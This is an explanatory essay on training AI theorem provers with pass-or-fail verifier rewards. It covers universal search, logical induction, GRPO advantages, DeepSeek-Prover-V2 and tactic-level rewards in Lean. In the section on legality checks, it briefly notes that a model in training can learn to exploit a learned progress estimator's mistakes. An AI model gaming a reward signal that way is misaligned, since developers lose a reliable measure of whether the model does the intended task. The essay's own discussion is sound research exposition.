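If choosing questions is part of reasoning, a training method could try to reward that too. Bengio and Whitammer propose that a good library of theorems is a compressed version of the set of all provable statements, which is far too large to list. The library should be short, but many other provable statements should follow from it in a few steps. The value of adding a new theorem t to an existing library T depends on how many more statements someone could then derive in at most k steps, weighed against the extra length.

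If a library has no general rule about the order of addition, adding the theorem 2 + 3 = 3 + 2 helps with almost nothing else. The general theorem a + b = b + a takes up about as much space and settles every statement of that form in one step. Under a verifier reward, both proofs would receive 1.

Bengio and Whitammer also expect useful theorems to be surprising. If a system assigns a statement a 50% probability of being true, learning whether it is true provides one bit of information. At 99%, the expected gain is only about 0.08 bits. The same idea leads to a test of understanding. A system that understands an area should be able to predict which new statements are provable before it tries to prove them, and researchers could check its predictions against a part of Mathlib held out of its training data.

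The essay reports no experiments. Its objective would take too much computation to evaluate directly, so Bengio and Whitammer suggest approximations, such as counting how often later proofs use a theorem. Their proposal still makes the argument from understanding more precise, because it replaces a vague complaint about missing insight with abilities that researchers could measure. It also implies that the gap comes from what developers have chosen to reward, and that a different reward might close it.

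### How far the argument from understanding reaches

One reply is that a process should be judged by what it achieves, and Thurston's own career lends this some support. Early on, he proved several dramatic theorems about foliations, a subject in geometry, and wrote them up in a difficult style that assumed a lot of background. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were leaving the field and advising others not to enter it. His papers hadn't spread much understanding, but he had clearly reasoned his way to the theorems. So a system's failure to explain a proof is weak evidence about how it found the proof. Similarly, Cohn (2026) finds in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that AI solutions are often cryptic, messy and needlessly complicated, but allows that they may contain new and important ideas.

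Critics also dispute how much understanding mathematics requires. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), argues that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested. Some proofs, such as the classification of finite simple groups, run to thousands of pages, too many for any one person to absorb. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had answered Thurston along similar lines in *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”* (1994), where they held that understanding comes on many levels and that Thurston was describing the level a teacher might want for students.

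Thurston was defending himself against Jaffe and Quinn, who had criticised speculative mathematics and used his work as an example. Readers often forget this context, according to *Mathematical Illustration* (2026). The exchange had nothing to do with AI, and Thurston even called the project of formalising mathematics by computer "very worthwhile". His essay is good evidence of what mathematicians value, but it can't settle what a machine can do.

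Gowers objects to the declaration's ranking of understanding as the primary goal. He says some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as a means to that, while for others it is the other way round. He doesn't think either attitude is wrong. His objection is fair, but it is weaker against the claim that forming concepts is part of mathematical reasoning, because he says even the problem-solvers treat conceptual understanding as very important.

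M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich whose reply appeared alongside Nguyen's, asks why we should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but remain limited in other ways. At the moment, AI's abilities do seem uneven. *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (dynomight, 2026), a blogger's account of working with general-purpose models, reports that AI can often do in minutes what used to take hours. But the blogger's overall productivity has risen by only about 50%, because AI is still bad at other parts of the work. A 50% gain means that the same work takes two-thirds of the time, so the steps that AI speeds up so much probably took only about a third of the original time. This is one person's estimate, and the situation could change quickly.

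### Where the views predict different things

Some of this disagreement is about how to use the word "reasoning", which no experiment can resolve, and the rest is about facts. The view that proving is only one part of reasoning is compatible with either of the other views, so it implies no answer to some questions.

| Question | If rewarding accepted proofs produces reasoning | If people and computing power deserve most of the credit | If proving is only one part of reasoning |
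|---|---|---|---|
| What does a pass-or-fail reward teach? | Methods that work on unfamiliar theorems | Habits that suit problems like those in training | How to find proofs, but not how to choose questions or explain results |
| Does training add new ability? | The trained model proves theorems that the original model could not reach in any realistic number of tries | The original model catches up if it gets enough tries | No prediction |
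| How much depends on search? | The model still does well with far fewer tries | Most of the success disappears with far fewer tries | No prediction |
| Where can training problems come from? | Systems can invent problems and keep improving on them | Progress slows when people stop supplying problems | Systems can invent many problems, but few that mathematicians would want to ask |
| Does it matter who writes the formal statements? | Systems do nearly as well when software writes them | Success falls when people stop writing and correcting them | Deciding what a statement should say is a separate skill |
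| Does the ability extend beyond competitions? | It extends to research problems | It extends mainly to areas where people have already built a large formal library | It extends to problems that someone has already stated, but much less to work that needs new concepts |

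## Whether mathematical inference can be understood as optimisation

Training a prover is a form of optimisation, which means adjusting something to make a number as large or as small as possible. Here the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, and the number is the average reward. Since the result is a model that writes valid proofs, it is tempting to conclude that mathematical inference is a kind of optimisation. That conclusion runs together three claims:

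- Valid inference is itself a kind of optimisation.
- Finding a proof is an optimisation problem.
- Optimisation can produce a system that finds proofs.

Experiments in training provers, such as Kaliszyk and colleagues' in 2018, directly test whether optimisation can produce a system that finds proofs. They are weaker evidence that finding a proof is an optimisation problem, because the researchers set it up as one before training began. They are almost no evidence about valid inference, because the checker's rules, such as those in Lean's kernel, do not change during training.

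### Choosing a proof and making it valid

Inference and optimisation are mathematically linked. *A scheme for unifying optimization and constraint satisfaction methods* (Hooker, Ottosson and colleagues, 2000) pairs every optimisation problem with an inference problem. The optimisation problem is to find the smallest value that a quantity can take under given constraints. The inference problem is to find the highest lower bound on that quantity that follows from the constraints. If a smallest value exists, the two problems have the same answer, and a solution to the inference problem is a proof.

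Suppose we want to minimise x + y, where x and y can't be negative, 2x + y is at least 4, and x + 2y is at least 5. Taking x = 1 and y = 2 gives a total of 3. To prove that no smaller total is possible, we can add the two constraints to get 3x + 3y ≥ 9, then divide by 3. The proof amounts to two multipliers, one third for each constraint. Finding them is also an optimisation problem, because they are the multipliers that give the highest lower bound on x + y. The tactic `nlinarith`, which OpenAI's triangle proof uses, does something similar.

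But optimisation only selects the proof here. If we multiply the first constraint by one half and ignore the second, we get x + y/2 ≥ 2, and therefore x + y ≥ 2. This bound is weaker than 3, but the inference is just as valid. Hooker (2026), in *Logic, Optimization, and Artificial Intelligence*, describes a similar division of labour, in which logic encodes the rules and optimisation computes what follows from them.

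We could call valid proofs optimal by scoring them 1 and everything else 0. This doesn't explain validity, because we need to know which proofs are valid before we can assign the scores. It does turn finding a proof into an optimisation problem, but we could do the same for any problem whose solutions can be checked, such as a crossword.

Finding a proof is an awkward optimisation problem. Many optimisation methods make a small change, keep it if the score rises, and repeat. But a proof with one fatal mistake scores 0, the same as random text, so a small change usually doesn't raise the score. Training avoids this problem by optimising the probability that the model writes an accepted proof, which can rise gradually, for example from one in a thousand to one in ten.

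### Finding proofs with unlimited time

A program can find proofs without training or any knowledge of mathematics. It can list every possible text in order of length, give each one to the checker, and stop when the checker accepts. If the theorem has a proof, this program will find one.

Finding a proof by checking every possible text would take too long. The part of the factorial proof that OpenAI's model wrote is more than 60 characters long. With about 100 possible characters in each position, there are more than 10¹²⁰ texts of that length. A computer that had checked a trillion texts a second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10³⁰.

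In the early 1970s, the computer scientist Leonid Levin found a much better method, now known as universal search. It goes through programs instead of proofs, running all of them in parallel and checking their output. A program that is ℓ bits long gets a 2^−ℓ share of the computer's time, so each extra bit halves its share. If an ℓ-bit program would find and check a proof in time t, universal search finds one in time at most 2^ℓ · t.

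The factor 2^ℓ depends on the program's length ℓ and not on the theorem, so universal search is slower than any given program by at most a fixed factor. But for a program of only 100 bits, that factor is about 10³⁰.

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, replaces this enormous factor with 5. His algorithm does three things at once:

1. It spends 10% of its time going through all possible proofs, looking for ones which show that some program solves the problem within a stated time limit.
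2. It spends another 10% calculating those time limits for the case at hand.
3. It spends the remaining 80% running whichever program has the lowest limit so far.

If p is any program with such a proof, the algorithm's running time on a case x is at most

5 · t(x) + d · s(x) + c,

where t(x) is the proven time limit for p, s(x) is the time needed to calculate that limit, and c and d are constants that depend on p but not on x. Suppose a much faster way to multiply large tables of numbers exists, but nobody has discovered it. As long as it has a proof of this kind, Hutter's algorithm would come within a factor of about five of its time limit on large enough tables.

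The drawback is the constant c, which includes the steps needed to find the proof by going through all possible proofs. Hutter admits that the constants are "tremendous". For a proof of 1,000 bits, about the length of 125 characters of ordinary text, his formula puts c above 10³⁰⁰ steps.

With a checker, a machine can always find a proof eventually, even without learning anything, so the main question is how it finds one quickly. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) therefore measure the value of learning by the time it saves. They prove that the largest possible saving depends on how much information the training data shares with the solution. Each shared bit can halve the time, so 20 shared bits could reduce a million hours to about one.

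Achille and Soatto's theorem describes an ideal learner, so it doesn't show how much a particular prover has learned, but it does suggest what to measure. They warn that systems with enough computing power could become "savants" that solve problems by brute force without learning strategies they can use elsewhere, so they recommend judging a system by its success per unit of time or computation. By that standard, solving a hard problem means little unless we know how much computation the prover used.

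The same question arises about people. Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, points out that people prove difficult theorems even though our brains evolved on "jumping in trees, not on writing math articles". He suspects that we have an efficient, general method of guessing. It would not simply try short proofs first, because a short proof can be harder to find than a long one. Levin's own method orders candidate proofs by the length of the program that produces each one and by how long that program runs.

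If Levin is right, the constant factors in universal search need not be enormous. But the method would need a very concise way of describing programs, since every extra bit doubles the search time. He takes the fact that we largely agree about what is neat and what is cumbersome as a hint that people have one. He calls this "just a feeling", and how small the factors can be is an open mathematical question.

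### The arithmetic of a twenty-step proof

Learning can greatly shorten the search for a proof, even if the resulting policy is often wrong. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, each with 100 options, only one of which is right. That makes 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, candidate proofs. Suppose training produces a policy that makes the right choice half the time at each step. It gets all 20 right with probability 1/2²⁰, so it needs about a million whole attempts on average, which cuts the work by a factor of about 10³⁴.

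A signal that confirmed progress at each step would save far more, because the prover could repeat a step until it got the signal and then move on. In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) analyse a random choice between two options at each of D steps. They prove that success takes D · 2^D choices on average when only whole attempts are checked, and 2D when a perfect signal checks each step. For 20 steps, that is about 21 million choices compared with 40.

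| Chance of the right choice at each step | Average number of whole attempts | Average number of single-step tries with a perfect signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (blind guessing) | 10⁴⁰ | 2,000 |
| 50% | 1,048,576 | 40 |
| 80% | 87 | 25 |
| 90% | 8 | 22 |

Small improvements at each step compound over a whole proof. If a proof has 20 steps and every step must succeed, raising the chance of success at each step from 50% to 80% makes completing the proof about 12,000 times more likely. A prover that suddenly starts solving a problem may therefore have improved only moderately at each step. Real proofs are more forgiving than this example, since a theorem usually has many proofs and a prover can often recover from a poor step.

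Lean does give feedback after every tactic, but it confirms only that the step is legal. Suppose the goal is to prove that 7 is even or 7 is odd. The tactic `left` replaces this goal with its first half, that 7 is even. Lean accepts the step because proving either half would be enough, even though it turns an easy goal into an impossible one. In the factorial proof, `use n + 2` would have been another legal step of this kind.

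In *Aesop*, a paper about a Lean tactic that searches for proofs, Limperg and From (2023) call a step "unsafe" if it can turn a provable goal into an unprovable one. Splitting "P and Q" into two goals is normally safe, because anyone who can prove the whole can prove each part. Aesop's users roughly estimate how likely each unsafe step is to lead to a proof, since Lean can't provide that estimate.

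Checking legality still helps. If Lean immediately rejected 90 of the 100 options at each step, blind search would face 10²⁰ candidates instead of 10⁴⁰, but that is still far more than 2,000 tries. Developers can also train a second model to estimate progress. However, *VeriGate* (2026) notes that such models can be biased, and that a system in training can learn to exploit their mistakes. A learned estimate therefore lacks the reliability that made the checker attractive.

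### Undecidability and the length of proofs

No program could supply a perfect progress signal for every theorem. To confirm that a step makes progress, it would have to determine whether the remaining goals have proofs. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that there is no machine that, given any formula U of a standard system of logic, "will eventually say whether U is provable" (quoted in the blog post *godels lost letter*, 2009).

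The program that tries every text stops if a proof exists and otherwise runs forever. While it is running, an observer cannot be sure which case it is in. A prover in training faces the same difficulty, because it gets a reward of 0 both when a statement has no proof and when it gave up too early to find one.

Looking for a disproof at the same time, as AlphaProof did, settles some of these cases but can't settle all of them. The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system with explicit rules and enough arithmetic has statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. This limits human mathematicians who work within such a system as much as it limits machines. It hardly matters in competitions, because the organisers choose problems they know how to solve.

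Whether a formula has a proof becomes decidable if proofs are limited to n symbols, because a program can check all of the finitely many texts up to that length. The remaining obstacle is the number of steps required. In the letter *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, Gödel (1956) asked how quickly this number has to grow with n. He let φ(n) be the number of steps that the best possible machine needs, for the hardest formula, to decide whether it has a proof of length n.

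Gödel asked how fast φ(n) must grow, where φ(n) is the largest number of steps the best possible machine needs to decide whether a formula has a proof of length n. He saw that the consequences would be enormous if it grew only in proportion to n or n². Mathematicians could choose a very large n and run the machine, and if it found no proof, they would have no reason to think further about the problem. Machines could do all of a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions except choosing the axioms, even though no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary formula is provable.

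He thought it quite possible that φ(n) grows this slowly. That would reduce the work of trying N candidates to something like log N or (log N)² steps. For the 10⁴⁰ candidates in the example above, that is about 133 or 17,700 steps, using base-2 logarithms.

Urquhart writes in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory* that Gödel's letter to von Neumann can be seen as the first formulation of the P versus NP problem, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. One example is choosing weights from a pile so that they add up to exactly a given total. Checking a proposed choice only requires adding them up, but nobody knows a method that finds a right choice quickly in every case.

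Gödel's φ(n) measures how long proof search takes in the worst case, but a useful prover only has to be fast on theorems that people care about. These could be much easier than the worst case, and competition problems almost certainly are, since students solve them in a few hours. Levin prefers to ask how hard it is to prove a particular theorem, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, instead of theorems in general. So AlphaProof's success doesn't suggest that proof search is always easy, and a proof that it is hard in the worst case wouldn't rule out excellent provers.

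### Beliefs about unsettled statements

Mathematicians also form opinions about statements that nobody has proved or disproved. A verifier reward gives no credit for these opinions. A model with good reasons to be 95% confident in a conjecture would get a reward of 0 until it wrote a proof, the same as a model with no idea whether the conjecture was true.

It is hard to say what would make an opinion about an unproved statement a good one. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) begin *Logical Induction* with the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. When Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs differ by less than some fixed amount, they were tempted to become more confident in the conjecture but had no principled way to decide how much more.

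Ordinary probability theory doesn't help, because it leaves no room for uncertainty about something that a person could work out but hasn't yet. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, because a true statement follows from any statement. Someone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 would therefore have to be certain about the digit too, without doing any calculation.

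Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a method that assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone settles them. They imagine a slow process that proves one theorem after another, and a reasoner that tries to predict which statements are true before the process reaches them. They treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 30% means a price of 30 cents.

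Suppose the reasoner gives a probability of 70% to each of two statements that can't both be true. A trader can sell one share in each for a total of $1.40 and will never have to pay out more than $1. Or suppose the reasoner keeps giving a probability of 20% to claims that particular distant digits of π are 7s. If about a tenth of those digits are 7s, a trader who sells a share in each claim for 20 cents will pay out about 10 cents per share on average and keep the rest.

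The *logical induction criterion* requires, roughly, that no trading strategy a computer can work out reasonably quickly can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm that meets this criterion. They prove that its probabilities become consistent over time and that it learns many patterns well before a slow process of deduction can prove them. For example, if no quick method can predict the digits of π, the probability it assigns to a 7 approaches 10%.

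Some statements have neither a proof nor a disproof. If shares paid out only when someone proved a statement, shares in such a statement and in its negation would both be worthless, although one of the two has to be true. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that logical induction avoids this by considering every consistent way of assigning "true" and "false" to the statements. The probabilities of a statement and its negation can then add up to 1, even if neither has a proof.

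Logical induction gives a standard for uncertain reasoning, but not a practical way to do it. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently, doesn't choose which questions to work on, and may take an extremely long time to reach good probabilities. It also relies on a separate, slow process to prove theorems. Logical induction makes the comparison between inference and optimisation more plausible for assigning probabilities than for proving, because a probability can be improved by degrees, while a proof is either valid or not. For example, if a digit of π hasn't been computed, a 12% probability that it is 7 is better than a 20% probability, because all ten digits seem equally likely.

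Some provers do learn something like these probabilities. But the predictor in Kaliszyk and colleagues' program learned from the program's successes and failures, so a provable position that the program never proved counted the same as an unprovable one.

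## What a model can learn from a pass-or-fail signal

A verifier reward gives a model one number per attempt, and every failure gets the same 0. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) quantifies how little information this provides. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit per attempt, and only when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, failure is so predictable that the average is about 0.011 bits per attempt.

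A model that learns by predicting existing text gets far more information. The essay estimates that each token, a short piece of text such as a word or part of one, provides up to 16 bits early in training and about 3 bits later. The largest DeepSeek-Prover-V2 model, by contrast, got at most one bit per attempt from Lean's verdicts. Each training step used 8,192 attempts, so the verdicts provided at most 8,192 bits, or one kilobyte. Ren and colleagues report that the model writes about 6,750 tokens per attempt on miniF2F when it explains its reasoning before giving the proof. If its training attempts were equally long, it wrote about 55 million tokens per step to get that kilobyte.

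These figures are upper limits on learning, and the essay includes the caveat that some kinds of information are more useful than others. Whether a proof succeeded always matters for proving theorems, unlike the exact wording of a hasty online comment, which is rarely useful.

### How GRPO turns verdicts into updates

GRPO, the algorithm that trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2, first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek paper. It gives each attempt in a group an advantage, a number that determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for language models, gives the formula for attempt i:

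Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).

Here rᵢ is the attempt's reward, mean(r) is the group's average reward, and std(r) is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around that average. Training makes every token in the attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose Lean accepts one of 32 attempts. The average reward is 1/32, or about 0.031, and the standard deviation is about 0.174. The accepted attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.031) / 0.174, or about 5.6. Each failure gets (0 − 0.031) / 0.174, or about −0.18. The one success therefore counts as much as the 31 failures together.

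| Accepted attempts out of 32 | Advantage of each accepted attempt | Advantage of each rejected attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 5.57 | −0.18 |
| 8 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 16 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 31 | 0.18 | −5.57 |
| 32 | 0 | – |

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems on which almost all attempts have the same result. When one attempt in 32 succeeds, the division multiplies each difference from the average by almost 6, compared with 2 when half succeed. A variant named Dr. GRPO leaves the division out. In *Leanabell-Prover*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried both versions on Lean proofs and saw little difference in training. They also gave failed proofs a negative reward instead of 0, but this does not change the advantages under the standard formula.

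If all 32 attempts fail or all 32 succeed, every reward equals the average, and the formula would divide 0 by 0. Programs avoid this by adding a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) explains. Every advantage is then 0, so the model learns nothing from these attempts.

Suppose the model proves a theorem once in 1,000 attempts. The chance that a group of 32 attempts contains at least one success is 1 − 0.999³², or about 3%. In a batch of 256 such problems, only about eight would affect the update, and the computation spent on the other 248 would be wasted. At a success rate of 1%, just over a quarter of groups contain a success, and at 10% almost all of them do.

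*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) examined how these wasted groups affect learning by comparing two versions of GRPO at many points during training. Relative performance was worse when the model failed every attempt on a larger share of the problems, with a correlation of −0.86. But a weaker model also fails more problems completely, so the correlation doesn't prove that the wasted groups caused the worse performance.

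### Which steps get the credit

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. A pointless step, such as AlphaProof's induction on the number 12, would get as much credit as the proof's key idea. Over many attempts, however, training can reinforce useful steps more than pointless ones, because useful steps appear more often in successful proofs.

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, work out when this happens. They analyse a simplified language model that chooses from a fixed set of skills at each step, and they define a ratio for each choice:

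ρ = P(success if the model makes this choice) / P(success if it doesn't).

On average, training makes the choice more likely if ρ is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. A step that neither helps nor hurts has a ratio of 1, so its probability doesn't change on average. In the factorial problem, ρ is well above 1 for n + 1, because no other witness can lead to a proof. If every correct step has a clear advantage, the number of updates the model needs grows roughly with the square of the solution's length, and nobody has to mark the individual steps.

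The ratio also depends on what the model is likely to do next, which can push training toward a worse policy. In one example, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model has to append two digits. The checker always accepts "1, 1" but accepts "2, 2" only when the prompt is 1, so writing 1s is the better policy.

Suppose the model initially writes 1 a quarter of the time at each position. If its first digit is 1, it succeeds 25% of the time. If its first digit is 2, it succeeds 37.5% of the time, because it usually writes a second 2 and 22 is correct for half the prompts. Training therefore favors 2s, and the model's success rate stops rising at 50%. If the model had initially written 1 more than a third of the time, the same training would have raised its success rate to 100%.

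A prover might get stuck in a similar way. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024) observed that language models reason in detail when they solve problems in ordinary language, but in Lean they often use brute force, stringing together powerful tactics. If a model is bad at structured proofs, brute force may earn more reward at first, even if structured proofs would eventually let it prove more theorems. Xin and colleagues had another language model add explanations to the example proofs, so that their prover would learn to plan before reinforcement learning began.

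The simplified model is a less reliable guide to Lean in one respect, because its checker tests only the final answer and so can reward an answer reached through wrong steps. Lean rejects a proof that contains an invalid step, although it accepts useless steps.

### Finding the first successes

When a model never succeeds, a more sophisticated training algorithm may not help. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested this in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* They gave a small language model a list of the connections in a network with ten branches, each ten points long, and asked for the path from the center to the end of a particular branch. The model never found a correct path, so it learned nothing from ordinary training with Dr. GRPO.

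Prakash and Buvanesh then tried three methods designed for scarce rewards. Two score each intermediate step by how much it improves the chance of solving the puzzle. One measures that chance with the model being trained, which never solved a puzzle from any step, so every step scored 0. The other uses a separate model. They tried separate models that solved about 65% and 85% of the puzzles, but the model being trained still failed and often ended up repeating the same characters. The third method, which rewards a set of attempts if at least one succeeds, also failed.

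Adding smaller networks, with five branches of five points, solved the problem without any change to the algorithm. Even easier networks did not help. The model learned to check two branches and stop when there were only two, and to look up the answer directly when each branch had only two points. But a mixture of all the sizes worked, so the experimenters didn't need to know the right size in advance.

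Prakash and Buvanesh leave open whether this applies to mathematics, but people who train provers select their problems with the same difficulty in mind. Xin and colleagues kept about 4,500 theorems that their model could prove in some attempts but not all. Zhang and colleagues kept theorems that their model proved in 2 to 16 of 32 attempts. If a theorem's true success rate is 2 in 32, about 87% of new groups will include a success, compared with 3% for the one-in-1,000 theorem.

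This selection makes training efficient by leaving out the theorems the model can't yet prove. To learn from those theorems, the model needs another source of successful proofs.

### How DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learned harder proofs

Ren and colleagues got such proofs by dividing the work between two models. DeepSeek-V3, a large general-purpose language model, wrote the plans, and a much smaller prover with 7 billion parameters filled in the details. The process had four steps:

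1. DeepSeek-V3 worked through a problem in ordinary language and wrote an outline in Lean. The outline was a series of intermediate claims, or subgoals, with the placeholder `sorry` where each proof should go.
2. The small prover tried to prove each subgoal, using the earlier subgoals as assumptions.
3. If it proved them all, the pieces formed a complete proof of the original theorem.
4. Ren and colleagues combined this proof with DeepSeek-V3's reasoning to make a training example.

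For the factorial problem, an outline might first claim that (n + 2)! = (n + 2)(n + 1) · n!, then that (n + 1)! = (n + 1) · n!, and finally that the whole expression equals (n + 1)².

Checking the subgoals separately saves work for the same reason as in the twenty-step proof. If the small prover has a 30% chance of proving each of six subgoals, it would prove all six together only about once in 1,400 attempts, but with 32 separate attempts at each it will almost certainly prove them all. This works only if the plan is sound, and Lean can't confirm that until every subgoal is proved.

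For the starting examples, Ren and colleagues chose problems that the small prover couldn't solve in one go but whose subgoals it could all prove. This gave them hundreds of examples, very few for a model with 671 billion parameters. They trained the large model on these and on proofs that came without explanations, which they collected through expert iteration, the search-and-retrain cycle that OpenAI's early prover used. The subgoals served as extra practice problems in that cycle.

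Ren and colleagues then began reinforcement learning with GRPO, using problems that were hard but solvable for the model. The model's proofs often departed from the plans it had just written, so early in training they penalized any proof that left out a planned subgoal. They report that this improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need many steps.

The extra penalty meant that the reward was not purely pass-or-fail. Lean accepts any valid proof, including a short one that ignores the plan. The penalty reflected the developers' view of how a model should work, which is the kind of human judgement that a verifier reward is supposed to make unnecessary.

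Much of the final model's ability may also come from the planning. During training, DeepSeek-V3 and the small prover together solved 90.2% of the validation half of miniF2F, and the finished large model solved 91.0%. Both figures come from problems that Ren and colleagues used in training, so they are a poor guide to performance on new ones. But they suggest that the large model learned to do by itself much of what the two models could already do together.

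The large model solved 82.4% of the test half, with 32 attempts per problem, when it explained its reasoning before writing the proof. It solved 73.8% when it wrote only the proof. Reinforcement learning is one possible reason for the gap, but the model had also learned the two modes from different examples, and it wrote about nine times as much text when it explained its reasoning.

### How much the reward added

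DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, the previous version, provides a cleaner measurement. Xin and colleagues used a reward of 1 or 0, with no bonus for following a plan. They tested the model at each stage of training on miniF2F and on ProofNet, a collection of problems from undergraduate textbooks, with 128 attempts per problem.

| Stage of training | miniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, shown three sample proofs | 29.7% | 9.7% |
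| After training on example proofs | 50.4% | 15.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 51.6% | 18.2% |

Reinforcement learning accounts for 1.2 of the 21.9 points gained on miniF2F and 2.3 of the 8.5 points gained on ProofNet. Xin and colleagues describe the reward as accurate but sparse.

Zhang and colleagues, at the Chinese company Kuaishou, trained two existing provers on more example proofs, then used GRPO to train them on Lean's pass-or-fail results. With 128 attempts per problem, reinforcement learning raised one model's score on miniF2F from 56.7% to 59.0% and the other's from 59.4% to 61.1%. They wrote that the stronger results they expected had "not fully materialized", and suggested that the underlying language model was too weak.

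The models had also learned to check their own proofs and correct mistakes, but this habit faded during reinforcement learning. Even if careful checking is part of good mathematical reasoning, a reward for accepted proofs can preserve the habit only if checking leads to more accepted proofs.

### Rewarding individual tactics

Lean also reports which tactics contain errors, and *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) turns these reports into an additional reward. If Lean accepts a proof, every tactic in it gets 1. If Lean rejects it, each tactic before the first error gets −0.05, and the faulty tactic and everything after it get −0.1. Kim and Yun subtract the group's success rate from these scores, then add the result to the GRPO advantage at the first token of each tactic. That token is usually part of the tactic's name, so the extra reward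 mainly affects which tactic the model chooses.

The training used groups of four attempts. If one succeeds, GRPO gives it an advantage of about 1.73 and gives each failure about −0.58. The total advantage, which also takes tactic scores into account, is 2.48 at the start of each tactic in the successful proof. In a failed proof, it is −0.88 before the error and −0.93 from the error onwards. If all four attempts fail, GRPO's advantages are 0, but the tactic scores of −0.05 and −0.1 remain, so the model can still learn to avoid errors.

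However, a legal tactic can still be a bad one, such as `use n + 2` in the factorial problem. The proof fails only later, in the algebra, so the bad choice gets the smaller penalty. That penalty also falls on the correct word `use` instead of on the mistake, `n + 2`.

Kim and Yun tested the method on two 7-billion-parameter provers, STP-Lean and a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. They first trained the DeepSeek model on 500,000 more proofs, because its attempts were too poor for reinforcement learning. Then they trained each model on 10,000 examples, once with GRPO's pass-or-fail reward alone and once with tactic rewards added.

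| Model and benchmark | Attempts per problem | Before | Pass-or-fail reward | With tactic rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, miniF2F | 32 | 55.9% | 55.7% | 57.1% |
| STP-Lean, miniF2F | 64 | 56.7% | 57.9% | 59.2% |
| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 32 | 17.2% | 17.4% | 18.6% |
| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 64 | 19.1% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek, miniF2F | 32 | 54.9% | 55.3% | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek, miniF2F | 64 | 57.2% | 57.4% | 57.8% |
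| DeepSeek, ProofNet | 32 | 16.8% | 16.8% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek, ProofNet | 64 | 17.7% | 17.6% | 18.5% |

The pass-or-fail reward alone had almost no effect on ProofNet scores and raised miniF2F scores by at most 1.2 points. Tactic rewards did better in seven of the eight comparisons. But the largest difference between the two methods, 1.4 points on miniF2F, amounts to only three or four problems, and some of the differences are no larger than the standard deviations that Kim and Yun report.

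It is also unclear why tactic rewards helped. In one control experiment, Kim and Yun gave every tactic in a failed proof the same penalty, so the reward no longer depended on where the error was. STP-Lean still reached 57.7% on miniF2F with 32 attempts and 58.7% with 64, about as good as the full method. On ProofNet it did worse than the full method, with 17.6% and 18.1%. Locating the error may therefore have helped on ProofNet, but it doesn't explain most of the gain on miniF2F, which might come from giving more weight to the choice of tactic.

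Tactic rewards were also a poor substitute for the verdict on the whole proof. When Kim and Yun removed the advantage term based on that verdict, STP-Lean scored 56.8% on miniF2F with 64 attempts, almost the same as its starting score.

In these experiments, a proof passed only if it was valid and Lean could check it within 15 seconds. A limit of 5 seconds gave the worst results, but 10 or 15 seconds sometimes worked better than 30. Kim and Yun suggest that a fairly short limit steers the model towards concise proofs.

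### What the model must already be able to do

A small amount of information can improve a model quickly if the model needs only a small change. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post, argues that most of what a model learns by predicting text has little to do with any particular task, whereas a reward for success is entirely about the task. According to the post, reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten updates. A reward can't provide the vast amount of information needed to learn a language from scratch, so on this account reinforcement learning works only when earlier training has already brought the model close to success. The post calls this argument speculative, but the argument fits the provers well, because they could already write valid Lean and their developers chose problems that the provers could sometimes solve.

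A program can find its first proofs without learning from human ones. Kaliszyk and colleagues' 2018 program proved about 13% of its test problems by taking random steps, so it had successes to learn from right away. A language model that wrote random text would have almost no successes to learn from.

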